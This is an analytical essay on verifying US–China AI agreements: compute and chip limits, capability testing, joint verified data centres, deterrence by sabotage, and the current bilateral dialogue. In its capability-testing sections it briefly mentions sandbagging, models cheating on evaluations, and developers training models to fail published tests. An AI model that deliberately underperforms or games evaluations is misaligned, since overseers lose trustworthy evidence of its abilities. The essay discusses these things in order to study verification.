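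Tonnage was a reasonable guide to fighting power as long as ships stayed similar, but designers soon learned to build more powerful ships of the same tonnage by using lighter engines and welded hulls. The treaty also limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the quality of their aircraft. By 1941 a carrier's planes could sink battleships far beyond the range of any gun, which nobody could have learned from the carrier's tonnage.

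Countries could also change ships after building them. A later treaty limited how many cruisers with 8-inch guns Japan could have, so Japan built its Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns. After leaving the treaty system, Japan replaced these with 8-inch guns.

### What carries over to AI

A compute limit resembles the 150-kiloton limit in two ways. Other countries may be able to detect the traces a large training run leaves, and they need an uncertain conversion to get from those traces to what they care about. Ho and colleagues' capability formula, S = k × ln F + b, also resembles the seismic formula, since each has one constant that sets the slope and another that shifts the whole line.

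But the rock below a test site stays the same, while b rises every year as methods and data improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, which would correspond to about 0.6 magnitude units in the seismic formula. The dispute over Soviet tests, which lasted more than a decade, was about a smaller difference.

The error is also easier to exploit, because a developer knows how efficient its methods are and its rivals usually don't. If it discovers a much better method, it can stay under a compute limit and still produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. This is the kind of large, hidden, systematic error that the Office of Technology Assessment warned about, and it makes compute limits more like limits on naval tonnage than limits on nuclear yield. Daley similarly calls compute a "feasible warning indicator" rather than a measure of capability.

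Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about AI verification. He finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures, and argues that with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than problems those systems overcame. His argument is plausible for chips and training runs, but it doesn't solve the conversion problem. Baker himself says a compute threshold should change as algorithms improve.

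Two governments could hold a joint experiment for AI in which each trains a model with an agreed amount of compute and lets the other test it. The result would show what one developer achieved with one set of methods at one time, and it could be out of date within a year. A government could also use its second-best methods to make the compute limit look safer than it was, whereas the Soviet Union could not change the rock under its test site in Kazakhstan. Inspectors who watched closely enough to prevent this might learn the other government's methods.

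The two sides would also need to agree on what to measure. American and Soviet scientists both used the kiloton, though they differed slightly on which energy to include. AI capability has no such unit. Testers who had the same DeepSeek model on their own computers still gave estimates ranging from five to eight months for how far it was behind its American rivals.

A counting rule may be easier to adapt. A treaty could assume that every large cluster is running the biggest training job it can, much as SALT II assumed the worst about each missile. Both sides could then check a number without having to prove what each chip was doing. A similar rule for capabilities would be much weaker, because a developer can test a model's most dangerous skills inside a building, where foreign radar can't observe the tests.

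## Agreements that limit chips and training runs

Most designs for an international AI agreement limit computing power, because other countries can observe at least part of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do. Some designs require better evidence than others. A government that has stopped training altogether could lose a great deal if it misses a single training run by a rival, while one that has only promised to announce its large runs can tolerate missing one.

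### Advance notice of large runs

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a certain amount of computation before it starts, and accept monitoring of it. The agreement doesn't limit the size of declared runs. Carrying out a run above the threshold without declaring it or allowing monitoring breaches the agreement.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and would ask for access to a site if they didn't match. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate too.

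Honest parties would declare their training runs before any satellite could detect them. Evidence of a secret run would come later, from a busy cluster with no declared run to explain it, a gap in the records, or an insider.

A simple model shows why a warning system needs less evidence than a cap. G is what a government expects to gain from an undetected breach, P is the penalty if monitors catch it, and q is the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay if:

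q > G ÷ (G + P)

Under a notice rule, the cheater gains only secrecy, because the same run would have been legal if declared. If secrecy is worth a quarter of the penalty, a detection chance of just over 20% is enough. Under a cap, the cheater gets a model that its rivals have agreed not to build. If that is worth nine times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 90%. (These values are only an illustration.)

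Daley adds that the bargain appeals only to governments that don't expect a small lead to last. A government in the lead that hoped for a permanent advantage would prefer to keep its runs secret.

Runs near the threshold would be hard to judge from outside. The estimate in the earlier worked example was uncertain by a factor of 2.4, so with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, an undeclared run that appeared to use 2 × 10²⁶ might still have been legal. The records would help, but they could also reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Daley expects governments to restrict the data for this reason, which would leave more doubt and lead the other side to demand more access. Developers also wouldn't have to declare improvements made by letting a model reason for longer.

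### A ceiling on chips outside declared sites

A treaty could limit how many AI chips a country owns, much as the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships. Two detailed recent plans instead try to keep nearly all chips at monitored sites.

In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Countries have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must then update the register at least every 90 days. A council, initially just the United States and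 China, can also limit annual chip production.

An undeclared cluster of 17 H100s would be a breach even if nobody had switched it on, so monitors don't need to know what the chips are doing. SALT II's rule for counting missiles had a similar advantage. Evidence of a large site can appear long before the site operates. At Huawei's Horinger campus, land clearing began 20 months before the first signs that a building was operating.

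Small clusters are the main source of error. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At that scale the evidence would have to come from sales records, domestic authorities and whistleblowers.

In a post about covert cheating, a researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, though the number should fall as chips wear out. Under the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions, each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, even 10,000 of them working together could complete a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, almost nine times the size of V4-Pro's. But the hidden chips would probably belong to many owners, few of whom could gather 10,000 for one project.

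The other plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited, licensed sites. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes that developers won't be able to build untrackable computing power for about ten years.

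If 98.5% of the scenario's 200 million H100e in 2029 were accounted for, the missing 1.5% would be 3 million, or about 37 times the Horinger campus. How much this matters depends on how fast the legal projects are advancing. Under Plan A, AI develops rapidly in the early 2030s, when a cheater with a fraction of the missing chips would be far behind the legal projects. Development then pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of a human genius, and a secret project could catch up. Scher and colleagues want a halt from the start, and they argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters as well as their share.

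### What a state can check alone

To verify a limit on computation, monitors have to know both how many chips there are and what the chips did. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking the uses a country declares from searching for uses it hasn't declared, and they divide each task in two. The last column of the table adds what a state could do with national technical means alone.

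| Task | Example of what to check | Without the rival's help |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that declared uses are accurate | A model's reported data, code and training compute | Very little, except through spies |
| Confirm that declared models meet the rules | Results of a test for weapons-related risks | Very little, unless the weights are public |
| Find undeclared uses of known data centres | Whether an operator left a large customer off its list | Signs that the site is busy, but not why |
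| Find undeclared data centres | Whether a country left a cluster off its list | A search using satellites, supply records and spies |

National technical means are therefore most useful for finding hidden data centres. Even there, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They consider intelligence work feasible without the other side's consent but say its effectiveness is unclear, and third parties would struggle to check its findings.

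Most of the other verification methods need cooperation. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Governments could start the programmes and interviews with little preparation, but cheaters could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers solve several open problems. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but they studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusion doesn't cover a cluster of 17 chips.

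### A ceiling on training compute

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines its chip register with limits on computation:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The post-training limit also covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement. The limits are low enough that they would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro used about ten times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level they expect to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

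Before a declared run starts, inspectors would see its code, its data and an estimate of how much computation it will use. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. At a declared site, inspectors might therefore discover a planned breach before it happened. These powers go well beyond checking a run's total FLOP, which *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues is too coarse a measure on its own to rule out covert development.

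From outside, a ceiling this low is very hard to monitor. The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Could outsiders find it if undeclared? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, very likely | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | The draft doesn't require registration | 2 years |

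A developer could break the limit in an afternoon at a large, well-known data centre, between two satellite images, so the site would need continuous monitoring from inside. The post-training limit is easier to break in secret, because 16 unregistered H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

If one country suspects a hidden cluster, it can request a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a site the other country hasn't declared or may be misusing. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and each country must accept up to 20 inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country still wouldn't know what was in the building.

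### A halt to large training

In practice, the draft's ceiling would stop the training of leading models by banning large new runs, but companies could legally keep their existing models answering questions around the clock. Monitors would therefore have to recognise training inside a busy data centre, possibly while the operator tried to disguise it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that current prototypes for this are probably ineffective, but estimates that stronger versions could delay forbidden training by at least a year if governments adopted them early enough.

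Switching the chips off is much easier to verify, and the draft requires it wherever monitors can't otherwise be sure. It may be the only kind of halt that analysts could check well by satellite at known sites. They would look for still fans and cold cooling towers, and could notice a restart within days. But the owners would lose all use of their chips, and hidden sites could keep running theirs.

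A halt also makes it harder to judge what a secret project might achieve, because nobody is openly working at the frontier. Some critics told MIRI that the treaty's authorities should run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a cheater might have. The MIRI researcher is undecided. Such a project would give monitors a better idea of the threat, but it might create the dangerous system the treaty is meant to prevent.

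### When a legal run produces a forbidden ability

Monitors could enforce any of these limits perfectly and still fail to prevent a dangerous model, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from a training run that stays within the limit. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that proving a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't show that the number was the right one.

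The draft's first measure is to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Its technical body would test models from declared runs to decide when a change was necessary. The body's director could act immediately if there was a security risk, but after 30 days the United States and China would both have to agree.

This works only for a few years. If training efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the size of cluster to monitor would have to shrink to a third each year. After three years, the registration limit would fall from 16 H100e to about 0.6, less than a single chip. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Tests of models from declared runs may also reveal little about what a rival could do with a secret run, because declared runs can use only approved techniques.

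The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and chips. Monitors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current pace, which would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.4-fold.

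A ban on some AI research would have a large benefit, but evidence of violations would be poor. About two-thirds of the recent innovations in a study that MIRI cites required less computing power than 16 H100s. Satellites could not spot a few people working with a small cluster, so monitors would depend on interviews and informants. A MIRI researcher admits that the institute does not yet have a workable definition of the banned research, and warns that verification will be harder once AI systems can do the research themselves.

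Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it requires ideas to be public. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic called for penalties for spreading new methods. One of the plan's authors replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI. Another commenter questioned the critic's suggestion that American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories, since both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and each could exploit it in secret.

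If methods are public, both sides know roughly what a given amount of computation can achieve and can set the threshold accordingly. Keeping methods secret may slow progress more, but the officials who set the threshold could be working from outdated knowledge.

Supporters can also accept that the limit will fail eventually and value it as a delay. If a dangerous ability would need R times the permitted computation with today's methods, and the requirement falls by a factor of f each year, the limit holds for:

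T = ln R ÷ ln f years

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that now needs 100 times the permitted computation would come within the limit in 2.6 years. It would take 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 13 years at the 1.4-fold rate that MIRI's guess implies.

One contributor to Plan A prefers a version that relies mainly on tight compute limits, and thinks it would often gain 15 to 30 years. For the same hundredfold gap to last that long, efficiency could improve by only 17% to 36% a year, far more slowly than in any of the main estimates. Scarce chips would slow research somewhat, but many innovations needed little computing power, which suggests that research wouldn't slow that much.

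Treating the limit as a delay is still the most defensible of the three answers because it is the most modest claim. But the length of the delay is very uncertain, because nobody knows R and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

### Detection before and after the model is copied

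Daley writes that if monitors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". A one-terabyte file, about the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, takes 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The evidence that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips appeared about seven months after V4 became publicly available to download. This was far too late to stop the run, though the evidence was still useful for judging export controls.

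A low ceiling helps monitors act in time because a large run crosses it early. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP after 28 hours but would take 116 days to reach one of 10²⁶. With the lower ceiling, monitors who found the cluster in the second week would have more than three months to stop the run before it reached 10²⁶.

Procedures use up some of that time. Under the draft, a country has five days to explain suspicious activity. The other side can request an inspection without waiting, but the council has no deadline for its decision.

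Even immediate detection may leave little time to respond if a government openly abandons the agreement and expels the inspectors. The 81,000 H100e at Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They think a government might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

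Late detection can still lead to sanctions, and that prospect may deter some cheating. Other countries could also try to keep the model's owner from getting chips to run it on. But Scher and colleagues expect controls on running models to be more intrusive than controls on training, and running a single copy takes few chips. GLM-5.3 fits on one server with eight H200s, which is about half the computing power the draft would let anyone keep unregistered.

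## Agreements and threats that depend on capabilities

A developer with better methods can build a dangerous model without breaking any limit on chips or computation. Governments could try to address this by limiting abilities directly. They could *ban* models with specified abilities, or agree on a *trigger*, which lets development continue until a model shows one of these abilities and then requires a pause. A government that can't get either agreement might instead threaten to sabotage a rival that comes close to a decisive lead. All three approaches require someone to judge what a model can do, often a rival's model.

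### What the parties would have to agree on

The ability needs a definition that two hostile governments would apply in the same way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, illustrates how hard that is. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A company can decide for itself what "sophisticated" and "well-protected" mean, but a treaty would need a list of practice targets and a rule for how much guidance is too much.

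The parties then have to choose the test. If they publish the tasks, a developer can train its model to fail those tasks specifically. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists transparent infrastructure and secret test content among its best practices. But if the tasks are secret, the developer's government would have to trust that they fairly measure the named ability.

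How hard testers work at elicitation matters as much as the tasks they choose, because a model that fails in one set-up may succeed in another. The agreement would have to specify the tools, the computation per attempt, the number of attempts, and whether testers may train the model further. The table shows how many failures in a row testers need to conclude with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below a given level. It assumes 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit that Britain's AISI sets for its long simulated attacks.

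| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 billion |
| 1% | 299 | 30 billion |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 billion |

The last row takes more than twice as many tokens as OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes proof.

Opponents of a treaty can always name a stronger method that the testers didn't try. Daley describes a precedent from the nuclear test ban debate. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but how useful it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Seismology alone couldn't settle which assumptions the treaty should use.

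Choosing who runs the test is also difficult. The developer's staff know the model best, but they have a reason not to look hard for a banned ability, because they would lose the model if they found it. A rival's testers would look harder, but they would also learn more about the model than its owner wants. A joint body is the obvious compromise, but it would need staff whom both governments trust and who can draw out a leading model's abilities, and many people with that skill work for the developers.

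Many tests will end without a clear answer. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at a simulated attack, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the test could not have shown whether the model complied with a limit of 10%. If an unclear result counts as a breach, a government can hold up a rival's harmless model by asking for one more test. Counting it as compliance instead would benefit developers whenever a test is weak. The parties could restrict the model while testing continues and set a deadline, but they would still have to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a clear result.

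A developer might also breach a ban unintentionally, because it may learn that its model has the banned ability only after training it. Unless the ban lets developers report and lock away such a model without punishment, they have good reason not to test thoroughly for the ability.

Under a trigger agreement, discovering the ability is legal. But the leading developer will probably see the ability first, and it has the most to lose from a pause. It would be more willing to report the ability if its rivals had to stop too, so somebody would have to check that they had. The agreement must also specify what ends the pause, which could be a date, a set of safeguards or a joint decision. A joint decision would let either government prolong the pause indefinitely.

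### How OpenAI decided about Astra

Even a developer may need time to judge its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that, after evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had not yet classified Astra, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test it too.

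On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that more evidence and further evaluations had persuaded it that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI had the weights, the training records and its own harness, and it could run the model as often as it liked. It may have spent part of those weeks preparing safeguards, so the delay is only a rough measure of its doubt. Even so, foreign inspectors with less access would probably not decide faster. By the time they finished judging one model, its developer could have a stronger one.

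OpenAI took precautions with its Astra model without being certain that it posed a critical cybersecurity risk. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and moved development into isolated environments. A treaty could likewise call for precautions while testing continues if a critical risk cannot be ruled out.

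The comparison has limits, because the Critical label did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber features, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Under a ban, OpenAI would have lost its most valuable product because of the same finding, so it would have had a strong reason to keep saying that the evidence was preliminary.

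The wording of the threshold would also have mattered more in a treaty, because lawyers would have argued about it. Reuters describes a Critical model as one that can carry out complex attacks "without human intervention". OpenAI's September announcement describes one that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a hint every few hours fits the September wording but arguably not Reuters's. Both are short summaries for the public, and the difference may be accidental.

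Tests also change. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, and in late September added Astra's results on the new versions, according to the change log of its safety overview for Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An agreement would therefore have to specify the version of each test and who may replace it.

### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

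The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have an explanation for why arms control is so rare, which Daley applies to AI. A state will accept limits only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival complies. But the same access can reveal weaknesses that the rival's enemies could exploit in a crisis or a war. Suppose that a state needs at least the amount of access A to feel reassured, and that its rival can safely allow at most B. They can reach an agreement only if:

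A ≤ B

The condition is easiest to meet when a state can check compliance from outside, because A is then close to zero, and hardest when inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

Testing a model exposes much more to a rival than counting data centres does. The rival's satellites can already see the buildings, so an inspector who counts them learns only a few more details. An inspector with a model's weights could copy them, and even one who sees only the model's answers could use them to train another model, which is called distillation. A thorough test may also require the developer's harness and a description of its training methods, and a rival's military would learn from the results what the model can and can't do.

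The tester also has secrets that a test could expose. A government needs a realistic copy of a military network to find out whether a model can break into that kind of network. Questions about biological weapons would reveal which methods its scientists consider dangerous. Both governments may therefore prefer a vague test.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, compare missile silos with biotechnology to explain why some weapons are easier to limit than others. They consider how easily observers can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets. Daley notes that these difficulties only partly explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has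 no standing verification system, and that disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

Daley places large training clusters between the silo and the fermenter. Like a silo, they are large, and they use a lot of power, but the same chips can serve companies, scientists and spies. A finished model is closer to the fermenter, because the skill that lets it find a software flaw for a bank's security team also lets it find one for an attacker, and a developer may sell the same weights to both.

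Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. Daley argues that the AI systems that detect cheating can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data, and that an inspected state has to worry about what future systems could learn from records it hands over today. If it holds data back, opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more access. His proposed remedy is *filterability*, meaning that the inspected state should be able to check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He mentions recent work that reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that the approach would work against a hostile government.

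### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues propose a technical answer with two parts. Governments would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres, and they would build a *mutually verified data centre*, where both sides have checked the equipment and computers can process private data without revealing it to either side. A capability test there could work as follows:

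1. The two governments choose a site that neither controls alone. Experts from both inspect the chips and the software, and guard the site afterwards.
2. Verification hardware at the developer's own data centre records a *hash* of the model's weights. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash changes too, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
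3. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the joint data centre, and the other government sends its encrypted test.
4. A sealed system unlocks both. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the recorded one, so that the developer can't submit a weaker model.
5. The system runs the test and releases only what the governments agreed on, such as "pass" or "fail".
6. It deletes the weights, the test and the model's answers.

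The verdict itself could carry very little stolen information. A yes-or-no result conveys at most one bit, so 1,000 tests could leak at most 1,000 bits of a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which takes up about 8 trillion bits. But even a few bits can be sensitive. For example, both governments would be very interested in a result that showed whether the model can break a particular missile-control system.

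This protection denies testers much of the evidence they normally use. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. A government that received only "pass" or "fail" could not notice such a problem. The sealed system could run another AI model to look for cheating, but both governments would then have to trust that model's judgement. Testers also couldn't examine failed attempts to work out which tool would have helped, so they would find it harder to draw out the model's full ability.

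The joint data centre can test only the models it receives. A developer could keep its best model out of the system or combine several models that each passed alone. The proposal therefore also needs verification hardware in ordinary data centres, which could help show which models are running there. Harack and colleagues list systems made from several models, distillation and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance in a test) among the open-ended challenges in evaluating AI.

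In 2025, researchers judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions such as rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. Nobody has built the system they were forecasting. The forecast also concerns rules for computation in general, and two governments with a perfectly secure joint data centre could still disagree about whether the test inside it would reveal a dangerous ability.

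### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A government that doesn't believe in such agreements might turn to deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe what they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it. Their argument has five premises:

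1. The first state to build superintelligence might gain a lasting military advantage, or it might lose control of the system. Its rivals would be in danger in both cases.
2. A rival would rather sabotage the project than accept that danger.
3. Sabotage is feasible, because the project depends on large data centres, power supplies and many employees. A rival could start by spying, go on to hacking that spoils a training run, and eventually bomb the data centre.
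4. The rival would recognise the danger early enough to act.
5. The leader expects all of this, so it doesn't try to gain a decisive lead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has continued to warn about loss of control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his essay of 22 November 2026, in which he finds it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

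The weakest premise is that the rival would recognise the danger in time. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but recognising a decisive lead in AI requires predicting what a model, or its successor, will soon be able to do. Outsiders could not have told from GLM-5.2 how much better Z.ai would make it at hacking within three months. OpenAI had full access to Astra and still needed 25 days to decide whether the model had reached one threshold in one field. A foreign intelligence agency might get its first clear sign of the danger only after the developer had used the new model.

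Suppose a state believes with probability p that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Losing the race would cost it L, and sabotage, including retaliation, would cost it S. If sabotage always worked, it would pay when:

p > S ÷ L

Suppose, for illustration, that S is a tenth of L. The state should then act as soon as it sees more than a 10% chance that the danger is real. At exactly that level of belief, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat. The higher a government rates the danger of losing, the less evidence it needs to attack, so poor evidence may lead to a needless war as easily as to a missed warning.

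Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have several answers to this. One is espionage, because a large AI project involves many people and computers that a foreign agency can target. This is reasonable for projects as leaky as those at American companies have been. But relying on spying would give the leader a strong reason to tighten security, and its rival would then see less and might become more nervous.

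They also describe sabotage as a series of escalating steps, which gives a state options between doing nothing and bombing a data centre. A state needs less certainty to launch a mild cyberattack because the consequences are smaller if its suspicion is wrong, but the attack may also achieve less. Damaging the original data centre doesn't remove a finished model that the developer has already copied to another site, and spoiling a training run may delay the developer by only a few weeks.

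Their other answer is to make projects easier to see. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it complies with agreed limits, much as the joint data centre would. This brings back a worse form of the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because an inspector who learns how a data centre works also learns how to disable it. Supporters of MAIM can reply that mutual vulnerability keeps the peace, and that the nuclear powers accepted it when they limited missile defences. Daley doubts that the comparison holds if one side thinks it can win the AI race permanently.

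The threat is therefore most credible against a large, slow project that depends on a few known sites. It would do little to deter a team that makes a sudden advance in post-training.

### Large training runs that lead to tests

A combined design uses training computation to decide which models to test, and the results to decide what to do about them. The European Union's AI Act already works roughly like this. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model doesn't pose serious risks. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, for example because of its test scores or number of users.

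The EU's rule treats compute as a reason to examine a model, so errors in estimating compute matter less than they would under a ban on large runs. For example, the usual formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro's pretraining, just under the EU's threshold, but including attention and post-training would probably put the total over it. Under a ban with the same threshold, that small difference would determine whether the run was allowed, whereas the EU's rule imposes duties that a large developer can meet.

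The threshold will still miss some capable models. The smaller V4-Flash is almost certainly below it, though it comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tests when it has more time to reason. The Commission can designate such models, but that helps only if somebody notices what they can do. The law also applies only to models that developers place on the European market, so it would not cover a secret foreign military model.

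Much depends on who does the testing and how much they can see. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher describes the limits of ordinary access, drawing on work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on a report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance why each question was relevant to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss what they had learned.

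*Embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company, can follow up on what they find. METR has tried this with one employee, who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and couldn't tell his own manager how it was going. The researcher wants to do much more of this. An embedded evaluator judging capabilities could see failed tests, new tools and a model still in training, which an outside customer can't.

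Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, goes further. As the METR researcher describes it, anyone could see nearly everything AI researchers can see and run any experiment they can run, but nobody could copy the weights. This would make it much easier to agree on which abilities are dangerous and to notice when a model acquires one. It would also require companies to give up most of their trade secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects governments will have to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. Placing a Chinese evaluator in an American laboratory, or an American evaluator in a Chinese one, would be harder to arrange than anything METR has done so far.

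### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit any capability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 they set up a dialogue that was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference in names is harmless for now, but a treaty on superintelligence in the narrower sense would need a common definition.

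The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Agreeing on that threshold is a small version of the problem with a capability trigger, and probably an easier one, because an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers leaves evidence of what it can do.

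The most relevant plan for capability agreements came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. If their specialists could agree on how to run a few tests, a later treaty could build on them. Daley points to an encouraging precedent in nuclear arms control. A group of scientific experts developed and tested methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system, but this took two decades, and AI specialists would have to work much faster.

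Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

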